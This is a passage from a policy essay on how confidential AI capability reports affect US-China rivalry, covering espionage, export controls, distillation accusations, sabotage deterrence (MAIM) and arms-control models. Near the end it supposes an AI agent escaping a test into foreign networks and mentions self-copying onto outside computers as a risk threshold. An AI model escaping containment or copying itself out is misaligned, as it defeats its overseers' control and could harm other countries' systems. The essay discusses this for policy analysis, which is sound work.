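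The stolen secrets did less to make Stalin hurry. He approved only a modest research effort in 1942, and its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, was still complaining about weak support in 1944. Soviet leaders had had secret evidence about the bomb for almost four years when the crash programme began on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The war against Germany explains some of the delay, because it had left little money or labour for a bomb.

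### Proved and suspected breaches

Hackers have broken into departments that now handle AI reports. In 2023 a group that Microsoft traced to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The group also took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. In December 2024 the Treasury, which now helps set the classified threshold for covered models, told Congress that Chinese state-backed hackers had accessed some of its workstations and unclassified documents. China denied involvement in both cases.

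American agencies say such attacks continue. CISA warned in August 2025 of a sustained Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to infrastructure networks around the world, and a year later NSA (2026) joined a warning about a China-linked group targeting the military.

The 2023 and 2024 breaches exposed unclassified systems. The best-known leaks of classified files came from people with security clearances, such as Edward Snowden in 2013 and the airman Jack Teixeira in 2023. No public evidence shows that a foreign government has stolen a capability report. But if Mythos broke into classified American systems within hours, as General Rudd reportedly said, a rival government with a similar model might be able to do the same.

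Some thefts from developers are also well established. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its researchers design models, although Delaney and Acharya note that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The files he stole mostly concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres, not what any model could do. Officials can also be careless with developers' secrets, as in July 2025, when a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

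The theft of a leading model's weights is suspected but not confirmed. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to some weights and designs. That judgement is based on weak security and capable spies, and no stolen copy has been found.

### What Beijing could infer in 2026

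The Commerce Department's export control letter reached Anthropic in June, at 5.21 on a Saturday morning Beijing time. By 8.59, 第一财经 had reported it in *Anthropic：美国政府发布出口管制指令，暂停所有外国公民访问Fable 5和Mythos 5* (2026). That evening, 财新网's *美国下达出口管制令 Anthropic全面关停编程大模型Fable 5和Mythos 5服务* (2026) included Anthropic's objection that other models could find the same flaws. Within a day, Chinese officials therefore had access to news of the letter and Anthropic's objection, but not to the Amazon finding behind them.

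Suppose Chinese analysts had thought there was a 10% chance that the United States had a model able to cripple China's networks. If they considered a sudden export-control order 80% likely with such a model and 20% likely without one, seeing the order would raise their estimate to 31%. But the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute. If the analysts thought this dispute made an order 60% likely even without such a model, their estimate would rise only to 13%. The same order can therefore alarm a rival or barely change its estimate, depending on how well the rival understands American politics. The controls ended after 18 days, which would have given the analysts a reason to lower their estimate again. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported the end of the controls without comment.

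The NSA's encryption warning of 2 December reached China just as fast. 凤凰网's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026) appeared before 7 a.m. Beijing time on 3 December. It pointed out that the NSA's two statements on 2 December differed on how serious the threat was, and that neither named the vulnerable systems or the companies.

A foreign code-breaker could still narrow the search. The NSA told operators to move to a set of algorithms called CNSA 2.0, so it presumably trusted those and doubted some of the ones they replace. The companies' joint statement later supported this inference. Chinese mathematicians now know that somebody has found something and roughly where to look, much as Flyorov did in 1942, but they would still have to steal the method or find it themselves.

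### Chinese reactions to Mythos

On 24 June, 12 days after the export order, the Chinese security company 360 presented a tool for finding software flaws. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it "China's version of Mythos". According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Zhou feared "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China had no comparable tool. He thought Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, and said 360 made up the difference by combining them with databases of known flaws and automated tools. The company said its tool had found 3,432 flaws, and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them.

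Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption* that Zhou also compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and said a Chinese equivalent would act as a deterrent. Zhou had a product to sell and sits on China's top political advisory body, so his speech was partly marketing and partly lobbying. 360 could hardly have built the tool in the 12 days after the June order, so Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April and China's exclusion from Project Glasswing are more likely to have prompted it.

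InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) relays an August Bloomberg report that Chinese officials were also worried about Mythos. They saw it as a possible offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic wouldn't let China use it for ordinary purposes. They were drafting responses, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones, but planned no immediate action.

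In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber showed how AI could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using the models against China. A day later, China's internet regulator published guidance that treats loss of control over AI as a core risk, so fear of American hacking had evidently not displaced concern about AI itself.

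After Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development and for the United States to curb Chinese AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate about AI risks as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). People in China had seen calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. Liu also didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI cheaply and openly.

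None of these people cited a stolen report. They based most of what they said on announcements by Anthropic or the American government, though Chen may have known more than he wrote.

### The distillation advisory

Chinese developers can learn a lot about released models by using them. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of going much further by training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes requests routed through proxies and shared subscriptions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

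American developers had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. China's foreign ministry rejected the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026).

A company that distils Claude learns a lot about a model already on sale, but it doesn't learn what Anthropic has told the NSA about the next one. Confidential reports therefore keep their value as secrets even if distillation is as widespread as the agencies say. The advisory also helped the other side a little, because it showed the six companies which of their methods the Americans had noticed.

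### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that learns of a threatening project abroad may try to stop it instead of catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers won't stand by while a rival uses AI to seek dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A threatened state would start with spying, then have insiders or hackers tamper with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the site. A state that expects this has less reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

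A threatened state has to know when to act, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that it often won't. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they may miss a better algorithm, which may matter more. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised American officials in 2025. A breakthrough could also come at any of a dozen or more developers, faster than spies can report it. States have a reason to hide their progress to avoid sabotage. A state that discovers spies in its laboratories can't tell whether they came to monitor its research or to steal it.

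Mistakes could do great harm. Suppose that being at the mercy of a rival's AI would do a state 100 units of harm, and that retaliation for sabotaging the project would do it 20. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20%. In the earlier example, analysts who read the June order naively would put that chance at 31% and favour sabotage, while those who allowed for the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic would put it at 13% and wait.

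In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, however, describes the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

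Confidential reporting could make this problem worse. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. If officials respond to reports by helping developers shut out foreign spies, rivals can see less of what those developers are doing. A stolen report might give rivals the missing information, but a report written for the American cyber threshold could describe a model's hacking ability without mentioning automated research.

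### Whether leaked knowledge calms or alarms

A leak calms a rival government when the truth is less frightening than what the rival had imagined. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear attack. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was coming. If Anthropic is right that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass, a leak of that finding in June 2026 could also have calmed rivals.

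Leaked capability reports will probably alarm rival governments more often than they reassure them, because developers have most to report when a model is unexpectedly powerful. That alarm may not make the race more dangerous, since in models of AI races a leak can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending partly on how much luck affects the outcome.

Learning what a confidential report said may also add little to a rival's alarm. Chinese officials and companies were already worried about Mythos because of what Anthropic had announced, and Stalin gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima. The Soviet case suggests that stolen details affect how quickly a rival can build something more than how badly it wants to. A capability report that gives test scores but no methods would save a rival less time than Fuchs's description of the bomb did.

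Visible government action can frighten a rival without giving it the details that might reassure it. American officials could have reduced this danger in June by publishing the technical finding behind the export order once Anthropic had blocked the bypass. Chinese analysts could then have checked whether their own models had the same ability. Anthropic said that at least one Chinese model did.

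## Whether confidential reports help or hinder agreements between states

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build a model that could shut down a power grid without human help. American officials could keep that promise only if they knew what American developers had built, because otherwise a company might break the agreement before the government found out. But their evidence of compliance would mostly be classified test results. China would want to see those results, but could learn from them which defences American models can beat.

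### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that both agreed to buy fewer arms could often keep the same balance of power for less money. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

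They attribute the failure of deals to the transparency-security tradeoff instead. In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. A deal fails if enough monitoring to deter secret arming would also teach the monitoring state so much that it would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. For example, if inspectors had to visit 40 sites to deter cheating, but visiting more than 25 would show them how to win a war, no number of visits would make a deal possible. If inspections revealed only whether the other state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

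Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so thorough inspections would have helped the United States overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks were. Satellites later allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on their first limits on long-range missiles without inspectors.

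The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that the United States couldn't accept them itself. They later devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Outsiders can estimate a large data centre's computing power from satellite images, but a model's abilities are harder to monitor. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are harder to monitor. They also expect inspections to be most dangerous where the item inspected sits beside other secrets. This is a drawback of giving the NSA the main role in judging American models, because an agency that breaks Chinese codes now holds evidence that could reassure China. A civilian body such as CAISI could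 probably share its findings more easily, though some of its testing is classified too.

An outside monitor could help by reporting only whether each state was complying. Each state would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the monitor, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this about its weapons inspectors. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements, some with light monitoring and some with intensive checks.

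### Trading technology for restraint

A leading state could also share some of its technology with a rival in return for the rival no longer pursuing the most powerful kind. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In each period, a state that pays for research may make a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and hurts the loser. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

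The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents because the leader has already tested what it shares.

If everyday AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal. If they are valuable enough, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and a deal may then work only when the gap is moderate. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, while a leader that is very far ahead has too little to fear from a race to share anything. In one numerical example, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind, but not one or three.

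The leader also shares only when the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in this example to a quarter of its original value, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of the gap.

A confidential report could therefore enable or prevent the bargain. Officials would be willing to share if they thought their country was two discoveries ahead, but not if they thought it was three ahead, so a report that corrected their estimate from one to the other would change their decision.

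A leading state can sometimes persuade a laggard not to race by sharing technology when offering money would fail. If the laggard takes money and stops its research, the gap grows until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can still work with some secrecy. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over one discovery on a fixed schedule. A government could do this without revealing everything its developers had reported.

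The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The original American and Soviet draft covered only stopping the spread of weapons. The promise of civilian help came after other countries objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The results are disputed. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

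For AI, the bargain would require a lot from the country that is behind. China would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first and trust it not to abuse the result. Chinese companies also already learn a lot from American models, through published research and, according to American agencies, through distillation, so China has less reason to promise restraint in return for technology it can get anyway.

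### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Even if both states stop improving their AI, the agreement may weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. During the pause, both states' computing power keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. That is twice its lag, because 81% of its progress initially comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If it waited two years to cheat, it would have much more computing power and need only 5.7 months. The gap in capability would look the same in both cases, but the leader would have less than half the time to notice the cheating and respond.

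Gan assigns each state illustrative values of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1 for a race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. If the other side detects cheating in time, the result is a race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. If the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to find cheating faster to keep the chance of timely detection that high, so monitoring costs more.

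| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Neither state will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, the amount it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The loss from monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up.

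Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both states also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. A slow response shortens the agreement, which lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme. Officials who already knew what their own developers could do might restart the programme sooner, so domestic reporting could help an agreement last.

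More equal rivals find it harder to reach an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost.

These dates depend heavily on assumptions. In a version where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Another assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting.

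Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose. If joining the agreement exposed secrets worth 0.3 to each state, the most either would devote to monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, and the agreement would fail after about 12 months instead of 18.9.

### What governments have shared

Allies have shared the most about AI capabilities. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, the forerunners of CAISI and the AI Security Institute, agreed to work together and jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That November, ten members founded an international network of institutes, without China. In an early joint exercise, they tested an open-weight model from Meta, which let them compare methods without revealing a secret model. Even cooperation between close allies can be fragile, as Britain found in September 2026, when the White House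 briefly asked developers to let American agencies test new models first.

American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptography findings of 2026. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). An ally can vouch for a secret finding without publishing it, but China has little reason to trust Britain's assurance about an American claim.

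Agreements between the United States and China on AI have mostly been agreements to talk. Their leaders decided in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Fudan University analysis, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators were the main coordinators on AI issues.

The main written commitments came on 26 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which will next meet in November, and an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The ministry also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House text, quoted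 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same on AI but uses the administration's term "super intelligence".

Neither AI passage defines an incident or requires either country to disclose what its models can do. Just before the texts appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. That description is still fair if a formal agreement needs binding terms.

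虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) links the incident channel to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. That spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has said that the near miss led to the channel, and the leaders had agreed to talk about AI months before CNN's report. The commentary adds that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that chip controls were not on the agenda.

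Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). For now it rests on Bessent's account, and China could deny having made it.

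### What a rival could safely learn

A state could share safety methods, broad risk thresholds and brief warnings about incidents to reassure a rival about accidents without giving it much of an advantage. To reassure the rival about a deliberate attack, the state would have to share evidence of its capabilities, which is much riskier.

Safety methods are the best thing for states to share first. For example, a better way to keep an AI agent inside its test environment protects everyone and reveals little about how capable the agent is. But states would have to choose carefully which methods to share, because some methods for controlling AI would also make a military system more reliable. Sharing methods also can't show that a state has peaceful intentions.

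A warning about an incident could be short. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered Chinese networks, American officials could tell China when it happened, which systems were at risk and how to stop the agent, without describing how it had escaped. China would learn that the agent could get out, but without a warning it might discover that anyway and mistake the intrusion for an attack. Governments may be reluctant to admit such failures, so a warning channel would work better if they agreed beforehand on what they must report.

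States could also tell each other which test results would make them hold a model back. Sharing a broad threshold, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers, would reveal little, but a detailed cyber threshold could show an attacker which defences a state considers weak. That is a good reason to keep parts of the American cyber threshold secret. Even a threshold that is safe to share would reassure a rival only if the rival believed the other state would follow it.

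Sharing full capability scores would give a rival the most information about the danger it faced, but would also show it where it was behind and what it could hope to achieve. Following the example of the 1980s missile sensor, two states could instead agree on a test that showed only whether a model was above or below a certain level. Confidential reports would help each government choose the right model for the test, but each would still need proof that the other had no stronger model elsewhere.
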